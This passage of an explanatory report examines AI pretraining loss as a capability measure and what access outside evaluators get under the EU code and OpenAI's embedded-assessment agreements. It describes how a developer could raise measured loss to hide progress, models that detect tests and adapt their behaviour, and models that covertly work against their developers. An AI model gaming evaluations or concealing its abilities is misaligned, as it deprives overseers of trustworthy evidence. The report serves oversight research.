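Release dates also affect the slope. GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, although OpenAI released it nearly three years later. GPT-4.5, from early 2025, already had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, from 2026. A curve of the lowest loss so far would therefore stay flat after GPT-4.5 until a 2026 model passed it, and its steep part would start later and cover a smaller drop. The acceleration is probably real, but the factor of seven reflects which models OpenAI chose to release as well as its progress in pretraining.

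Cotra and colleagues also suggest that OpenAI could address several of the doubts about the trend by publishing the same losses in bits per byte, adding results on text other than code, and giving the date when each base model finished training. Raschka would like the losses plotted against training compute, which would help separate the effects of better methods from those of larger training runs.

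### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December with the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan calls loss "an excellent research tool" because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The curve runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors.

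The two companies' values aren't comparable because each company measured its models on its own text and in its own units. Converting both to bits per byte would correct for the different tokenizers, but the texts would still differ, and repetitive code is easier to predict than varied code. Outsiders also can't do the conversion without knowing the average length of a token. A loss of 0.78 equals 0.28 bits per byte if tokens average four bytes, and 0.38 if they average three.

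Reports of Kaplan's post differ on what can still be compared. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) mentions the slopes of the curves, while Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) mentions only their shapes. The narrower claim is safer. If two models both improve by 2 nats per 100 bytes, the loss per token falls by 0.08 for a model that splits those bytes into 25 tokens and by 0.10 for one that splits them into 20. An outsider can therefore compare whether and when the two curves bend, but not how many nats each company's loss fell per year.

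Kaplan gives three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. Loss does not measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it practises tasks and receives rewards. Developers can also easily raise it without making the model weaker. Finally, a limit on pretraining could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour, as 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports.

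### Similar loss, different ability

To support the first point, Kaplan compared OpenAI's published losses with the models' scores on the AECI, Anthropic's own index of general capability. oaoage gives these figures:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

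GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in loss but by 22 points on the index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3 but scores 12 points below o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140. A rival company built this index, but a large gap in favour of o1 and o3 is unsurprising because they are reasoning models and GPT-4o is not.

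Ivanov estimated how much progress loss misses in open-weight models. The 19 reasoning models came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and had between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a public measure that combines many benchmarks, from its base model's loss and its release date:

$$\text{score}=a-b\,L+c\,t$$

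Here *L* is the base model's loss, adjusted for the tokenizer, and *t* is the release date in years. The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. The estimate for *c* was 6.9 points a year, so a model should score about 7 points higher than one released a year earlier whose base model had the same loss. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. About 52% of that yearly improvement (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) was therefore not reflected in the loss.

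This rough estimate is based on 19 models, and Ivanov is unsure whether it applies to closed ones. But both Kaplan's examples and Ivanov's estimate imply that an auditor cannot infer a finished model's abilities from its base model's loss alone.

Even for a base model, loss and accuracy can rank two models differently. Suppose two models each predict four tokens. Model C gives the correct token a probability of 0.4 every time, but gives some wrong token 0.5. Model D gives the correct token 0.9 three times and 0.01 once. Model C has a loss of 0.92 and Model D has a loss of 1.23, although C's first choice is always wrong and D's is right three times out of four. D's loss is higher because its one confident mistake adds more to the total than all four of C's milder ones. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, a 2026 conference paper, argues from a mathematical proof that perplexity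 can be unsuitable for choosing between models.

### Raising the loss on purpose

Larsen and colleagues, who work at the AI Futures Project, illustrate Kaplan's second drawback with an extreme case. A model that never outputs the letter "Z" could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite. The reason is that the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so a single token with a probability of zero makes the whole average infinite. (Ivanov had made the same point in a footnote two days earlier.)

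An infinite loss would be easy to spot, but a smaller increase would look much more ordinary. Suppose one token in 500 contains a "Z" and a developer trains the model to give each of these tokens a probability of one in a billion. Each one then has a loss of 20.7 nats, which raises the average loss by about 0.04 nats. At the pace METR measured for 2026, that would hide about three months of progress.

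Larsen and colleagues expect people to notice egregious gaming, and they think auditors might be able to detect subtler versions. Auditors would read the training code and data for anything suspicious. They could also train the model a little further to see whether its loss quickly drops, which would suggest the developer had hidden an ability. In the "Z" example, a short run on ordinary text should restore the letter.

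It may sometimes be unclear whether a company is gaming the measure, because choices made without any intention to deceive could also raise the measured loss. A company might train a model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in gaps in a text, to make a better product. It might also adopt an unusual tokenizer or a dataset that raises the loss in a way that further training cannot easily undo. Byte normalisation removes the most obvious effect of a new tokenizer, but an auditor would have to judge the other cases individually.

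### What an outside check needs

An auditor first needs prompt scoring on the base model. Top-k lists would omit the tokens that matter most, as in audits of training data. The auditor also cannot use the chat version instead, because later training changes its probabilities for ordinary text. Few APIs offer prompt scoring, and companies rarely serve the base models behind their closed products, so someone would probably have to run the test inside the company.

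The company would have to reveal only one number per document, its total log-probability, rather than the full logits that exposed the width of OpenAI's models in 2024. Proving that the numbers come from the right model is harder, because a company could score an older or deliberately weakened base model and release a product built on another. Trusted hardware of the kind Cai and colleagues recommend for hosts could record which weights it loaded, but an auditor would also need the training records to confirm that the released product started from those weights.

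Every company would have to measure loss on the same text, without knowing the text in advance. A developer that had the text could train on it to lower the loss, or teach the model to predict it badly to raise the loss. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared dataset. Ivanov used text written after all the models' training data ended, which greatly reduces the risk that a model has seen it, but later models may train on that text.

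Keeping the text secret is also difficult if the company's own computers have to process it. An auditor could draw a new random sample from a large collection for each test, or run the test on a machine that the company cannot inspect. To continue a trend line when the text changes, the auditor would need to score some older base models on the new text too, so companies would have to keep those models.

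The text has to be long enough to detect the difference in loss between models. Suppose the difference between two models' log-probabilities for the same token has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats. With 10,000 independent tokens, the standard error of the difference in loss is 0.005, more than twice the gap between GPT-4o and o3. Lowering it to 0.001 would take 250,000 tokens. Tokens in the same file are not independent, so a real test would need more, and many short files from different projects would be better than a few long ones.

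The evaluation format also has to be fixed, because oaoage lists it among the things Anthropic warns can shift the loss. One important setting is how much earlier text the model is given. If an evaluator cuts the text into separate chunks, the model has little context at the start of each one. Suppose the first 100 tokens of a chunk have an average loss of 2.0 and the rest have an average loss of 0.8. The overall loss is 0.92 with chunks of 1,000 tokens, but 0.81 with chunks of 10,000 tokens. Changing the chunk length alone therefore shifts the loss by 0.11, which equals about eight months of the 2026 trend.

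A published protocol would have to specify the chunk length, any overlap between chunks, any marker at the start of the text, and how to treat spaces and line breaks. It should define chunks in bytes, since 1,000 tokens cover more text with one tokenizer than with another. The auditor would then add up the log-probabilities and divide by the number of bytes in the original text, not in a version the company had cleaned or reformatted.

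Researchers can already do most of this for open-weight models whose developers release the base version, though hardware is still a limit. Ivanov had to leave out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it did not fit on the available machine. Ivanov published the study's code but did not publish the collected texts for copyright reasons, though they are available on request.

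## What access evaluators get under the EU code and company agreements

Anyone checking the losses that OpenAI and Anthropic have published would need special access to their base models. The dispute over how much access auditors should ask for is older, and the answer depends on what the audit has to establish.

### Whether black-box audits are enough

In early 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that auditors with only black-box access cannot audit an AI system rigorously, and listed five weaknesses of such audits. Cathy O'Neil, a professional algorithm auditor, responded to each of them that February in *Black box auditing is fine*, a post on the blog mathbabe.

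| Weakness, according to Casper and colleagues | O'Neil's reply |
|---|---|
| Auditors get no general understanding of the system and have to guess which unusual inputs matter | Auditors can use records of how the system treated real people, and they don't need to understand it |
| Auditors can't study the components separately | True, but an audit only has to decide whether something is going wrong |
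| A system can pass a discrimination test despite flawed reasoning | The reasoning doesn't matter if the system consistently passes a good set of tests |
| Methods of explaining a system from outside are often unreliable | True, but explanations of algorithms are nearly always nonsense |
| The results give little help with repairs | True, but repairs are an engineer's job, and an auditor who also made them would have a conflict of interest |

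O'Neil accepts three of the five points as facts but denies that they are flaws. The two sides are largely talking about different audits. O'Neil mostly means audits of systems that make decisions about people, such as a health-care algorithm that treated Black patients badly.

O'Neil is right about that kind of audit. Claude Fable 5.1's higher refusal rate for participants described as Black, for example, was unequal treatment no matter which component caused it. An auditor with a bank's full lending records could also compare approval rates without seeing any probabilities. But such records go beyond black-box access as Casper and colleagues define it, because someone has to make the company hand them over. A commenter on O'Neil's post pointed out that historical data can contain confounds, such as income differences between applicants of different races.

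The argument is weaker for an unused model, because it has no records. Even after release, thousands of harmless records can't rule out a rare failure. Some audits also test what a model could do if its safeguards failed. If a chatbot refuses every question about nerve agents, the underlying model may be unable to answer, or it may be able to answer in detail but sit behind a filter that somebody will eventually get around. An auditor has to study the model and the filter separately to find out which.

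O'Neil's reply about consistent test results also depends on a system behaving the same way in tests and in use. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests whether models secretly work against their developers, warns that models increasingly show evaluation awareness, meaning they can tell a test from real use and adapt their behaviour. A deceptive model could then pass every test in the set. Apollo Research concludes that evaluators need white-box access. Records of real use, the evidence O'Neil prefers, would also avoid the problem, but they exist only once the model is in use.

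Proving that a failure exists takes less access than ruling one out. One well-documented case of discrimination is enough to prove a failure, and evaluators can document one with black-box access. To claim that a model is safe to release, they need evidence about inputs nobody has tried and safeguards that may not hold.

### What the EU code requires

Companies make such claims under the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025. Working groups chaired by Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake drafted its Safety and Security chapter. Companies sign the code voluntarily and use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, though following it does not conclusively prove compliance.

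Appendix 3.4 of the chapter covers the teams that evaluate a model before release. Appendix 3.5 requires companies to give independent external evaluators adequate access under the same terms, subject to security measures such as background checks. Measure 3.5 separately covers external evaluators who study the model once it is on the market.

| | Internal and external evaluators before release | External evaluators after release |
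|---|---|---|
| Logits | Listed, "as appropriate" | Not mentioned |
| Activations and gradients | Listed, "as appropriate" | Not mentioned |
| Reasoning text | Listed, "as appropriate" | Required if available |
| Version with the fewest safeguards | Listed, if one exists | Required |
| System prompt | Listed, "as appropriate" | Not mentioned |
| Time | At least 20 business days suits most evaluations | No period given |

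The code doesn't name log-probabilities, but its wording, "logits (or other forms of raw model outputs)", is broad enough to include them. Evaluators have no firm right to either, because the code qualifies access with "as appropriate" and its list contains an "and/or". A company could provide reasoning text without logits and argue that it had complied. The code also doesn't specify whether evaluators should get the model's original reasoning or a summary.

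Companies can skip external evaluation before release if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. They can also skip it if they search early and find no qualified evaluators, but they must then account for the added uncertainty when they assess the risk.

After release, the rules are firmer about the items they cover. A company must give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the most capable version of its model on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, including any reasoning text from both. The exemption for similarly safe models still applies. The company may not retaliate against these evaluators for testing the model or publishing their findings, provided they follow certain rules, and in most cases it can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. Ordinary customers have no such protection against terms of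 service that restrict benchmarking.

Several other provisions deal with the layers around a model. Evaluation teams should have enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. Companies have to compare the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks at full ability. They also have to send a report on each model, including its system prompt and a description of the access evaluators received, to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies. The AI Office should therefore see system prompts that the public does not. But the chapter applies to models, not the applications built on them, so an instruction added to a single product, like the one in Grok's bot on X in May 2025, might not appear in the report.

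The code's purpose also limits who can benefit from it. The code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation. Discriminatory bias appears only in a list of model tendencies to consider. A researcher who wanted logits to repeat the dialect study on a closed model would have trouble basing a request on this chapter.

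The AI Act itself gives the Commission more direct powers, which it has been able to use since August 2026. Article 92 lets it evaluate a general-purpose model to check compliance when the documents it has obtained are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts for this and request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The article leaves the detailed arrangements to implementing rules. An API can return anything from text alone to full logits, so a useful request would have to specify which values to return, which filters to switch off and which system prompt to use.

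### Three levels of access

The code describes three standards that might count as appropriate: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. It does not spell out which kinds of access belong to each. Charnock and colleagues filled the gap in January 2026 with a taxonomy for evaluations of dangerous capabilities. It separates access to the model from information about the model and from the time allowed, and combines the three into access levels (AL):

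| | AL1: best practice | AL2: state of the art | AL3: more innovative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Text and raw reasoning, versions from different stages of training, versions without safety training, filters on or off | Adds log-probabilities, choice of sampling method, filter responses and further training on the evaluator's data | Adds full access to logits, activations, gradients and the filters themselves |
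| Information | System prompt, topics in the training data, design and performance of filters | Adds sampling settings, tool configurations and details of the company's own tests | Adds detailed contents of the training data, full internal reports and filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suggested for | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Step changes in ability, or release decisions that depend on the result |

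On this reading, a company can meet the minimum without giving evaluators any probabilities. But the taxonomy is the researchers' interpretation, and the Commission could decide otherwise. It is also unclear where logits belong. Charnock and colleagues count viewing logits as grey-box access, but their list for AL2 includes only log-probabilities, and logits first appear in AL3. For most of the audits described so far, it matters little which of the two evaluators get, because log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary give the logits up to an added constant. Providing only the top 20 log-probabilities would restrict evaluators much more, and the taxonomy does not specify how many they should get.

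Charnock and colleagues argue that log-probabilities are part of the state of the art because OpenAI offered them in 2023. OpenAI's strongest public models no longer provide them. The precedent shows that the company can offer this access, but an evaluator of GPT-6 Astra would now need a special arrangement to get log-probabilities, which were once available to any paying customer.

The three kinds of access affect each other. Detailed documents are of little use to a team with only a few days to read them. Log-probabilities can partly make up for a short evaluation because they reduce the number of samples a team needs. But one kind of access can't always make up for another. For example, a backdoor (hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input) is very hard to find from text alone, even with the complete training data.

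When the taxonomy appeared, the clearest shortfall was in time. External evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and no more than that with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with the 20 business days in the code. In a week, a team can run existing tests and look for obvious faults, but it can rarely design new tests or repeat ones that failed. Longer evaluations also have a drawback, because the company may keep changing the model and release a different version from the one evaluators tested.

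### Protecting the model and the test

Companies' main objection to deeper access is security. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's width, and an evaluator who studies a filter closely learns how to get past it. An evaluator who works for several companies could also accidentally pass know-how between them.

Charnock and colleagues propose safeguards that other industries already use. Evaluators can work through an API that returns internal values while the weights stay on the company's servers. The company can give them accounts that expire, restrict each person to the files they need and log what they open. Non-disclosure agreements add legal protection, and the most sensitive documents can stay in a supervised room on site. The researchers consider AL2 "clearly within reach" with these measures. Their view is persuasive for log-probabilities in particular, because the cheap extraction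 of OpenAI's output layers depended on logit bias. Evaluators rarely need logit bias if the API can score any text they supply.

Tlaie and Farrell (2025) had made a related proposal for evaluations that go deeper than black-box testing. They describe the threats to a remote evaluation, and technical solutions and safeguards for both the evaluators and the company's data.

Evaluators also have confidential information to protect. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that a company that sees a private test set could compromise it. They use "mutual privacy" to describe protecting both sides' confidential information. If an evaluator wants the log-probability of 1,000 confidential documents under an unreleased model, either the evaluator has to hand over the documents or the company has to hand over the weights.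 The code partly addresses this problem by forbidding companies from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of external tests without permission, but an evaluator can't easily check that they comply.

A secure enclave, a form of the trusted hardware that Cai and colleagues recommend for hosts, could hold both the documents and the model and release only the scores. A zero-knowledge proof could show that the company had run the agreed calculation without revealing the weights. Charnock and colleagues expect both tools to help, but note that they need to become more efficient on large computations. Some enclaves also require all parties to be online at once.

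### Raw and summarised reasoning

Many products show a summary of a reasoning model's chain of thought instead of the raw text. Another model writes the summary, adding a layer that can remove the information an evaluator is looking for.

Suppose 2% of a model's reasoning texts include a remark that the model is probably being tested. If the summariser drops half of these remarks, an evaluator who reads the summaries will find them in 1% of cases. If the company then switches to a summariser that drops 90% of them, the rate will appear to fall to 0.2%, although the model has not changed. Raw reasoning also helps an evaluator distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that has decided not to.

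In 2025, some evaluators began to receive chains of thought and more time, but Charnock and colleagues describe the access as inconsistent. Evaluators often got only limited information, much of which they could not verify. For one evaluation, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, which is weaker evidence than the results themselves. Government institutes sometimes got more access. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the UK's AI Security Institute and the US's CAISI several versions of their safety classifiers, documented vulnerabilities, and classifier scores.

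By mid-2026, METR was getting raw reasoning. METR (2026) lists what OpenAI provided for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June:

- API access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, which the name suggests had fewer safeguards
- API access with raw chains of thought
- a guide to setting up Codex for outside assessors
- updated answers to some of METR's questions about risk

The model access on this list fits AL1, since it doesn't include log-probabilities. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post before publication, so readers can't tell whether the company had anything removed.

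Good access to a model helps evaluators little if the layers around it change after the test. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI fixed a problem before launching GPT-5.5, and that in OpenAI's own tests the final setup blocked every confirmed serious jailbreak for cyberattacks. The AI Security Institute could not properly test that setup, so its earlier results did not apply to the safeguards users got, and the public had to rely on OpenAI's claim that they worked.

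### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

In November 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described outside assessments as a way to confirm the company's safety claims and protect against blind spots. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing finished models is not enough. It cites the attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on Hugging Face, which a test of the final version could not have caught because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may also come from models that a company uses only internally, and many of those risks depend on how well the company monitors the models.

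Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company and use some of its internal systems. On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised them "employee-like access". Anthropic had already made a similar pledge. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research welcomed the idea but warned that it might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings. Apollo proposed that each evaluation test specific safety claims made by the developer.

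OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms for three of them, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its own:

| Evaluator | Question | Access described |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Do models covertly work against their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Selected models and training checkpoints (copies saved during training), training data, test results, monitoring records, some staff |
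| Goodfire, an interpretability company | Is a training run going as intended? | Model internals, studied with Goodfire's own software |
| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records for that run |
| Transluce, a non-profit research lab | How well do OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour? | A handful of models, raw chains of thought, selected internal tests, many past transcripts, safety documents |

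Neither Transluce's terms nor the passages that Mowshowitz quotes mention log-probabilities or logits. Evaluators may still be able to get them. Someone who can run a checkpoint on OpenAI's own machines could probably compute them in minutes, if the company allowed it, and Goodfire's work on model internals involves deeper access than log-probabilities. But an evaluator whose agreement does not name log-probabilities has to ask for them, and under Transluce's terms OpenAI decides each such request.

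Log-probabilities would help assess at least one of the claims that Apollo Research is examining, that strong tests do not lead models to subvert their developers. The evaluators could score replies that would amount to subversion, looking for warning signs of behaviour too rare to appear in their samples. The scores would have the weaknesses described earlier, especially for a model that reasons before it acts.

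The model access in Transluce's agreement is close to AL1 in the taxonomy, but the past transcripts and internal tests resemble the information in AL3. The agreement's six weeks is also more than the 20 business days in the code. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced four months for its team of six, far more time than evaluators had with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Goodfire's agreement gives it deeper access to the model. In January, Charnock and colleagues had found no case of outside evaluators trying white-box methods on a closed model. But Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers to use in improving safety, though the company will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. O'Neil's objection to auditors who help with repairs applies here, so Goodfire's work is better seen as engineering help than as an independent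 audit.

The agreements also limit what the public will learn. OpenAI can ask Transluce and Apollo Research to remove confidential information from their reports, though both may explain how the cuts affected their conclusions. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the evaluators establish it independently. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though its staff will have access to at least one. Apollo Research considers such models among the most dangerous to leave untested. Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

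Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers computing costs and approves the staff who take part. Its announcement says the access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports similar criticism from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. She objected that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

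### Apollo Research's complaint

In *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, Faisal (2026) quotes Alex Meinke, head of research at Apollo Research, who said publicly in early December that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". The article also quotes the reply from Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, who called the statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access" that OpenAI had intended to give and said the company was disappointed because discussions were still under way. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

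The published terms don't settle who is right. OpenAI promised "selected" models and checkpoints for a first stage, which is vague enough to fit a narrow reading. Its description of the assessment is much broader. The four claims that Apollo Research is supposed to assess are:

1. training did not encourage models to subvert their developers
2. strong tests do not bring out such behaviour
3. models have not attempted it during internal use
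4. OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it

Evidence from one part of one model's training could support the first claim only for that part. It could not support the third at all, because that claim is about what models did while OpenAI's staff were using them. In a memo that Faisal quotes, Nightingale similarly called the access insufficient for the claims.

METR's assessment also covers a single training run, but METR is asking about that run, so its access can be enough. Apollo Research could also report on the part of training it has seen, as long as neither it nor OpenAI presents the result as true of OpenAI's models in general.
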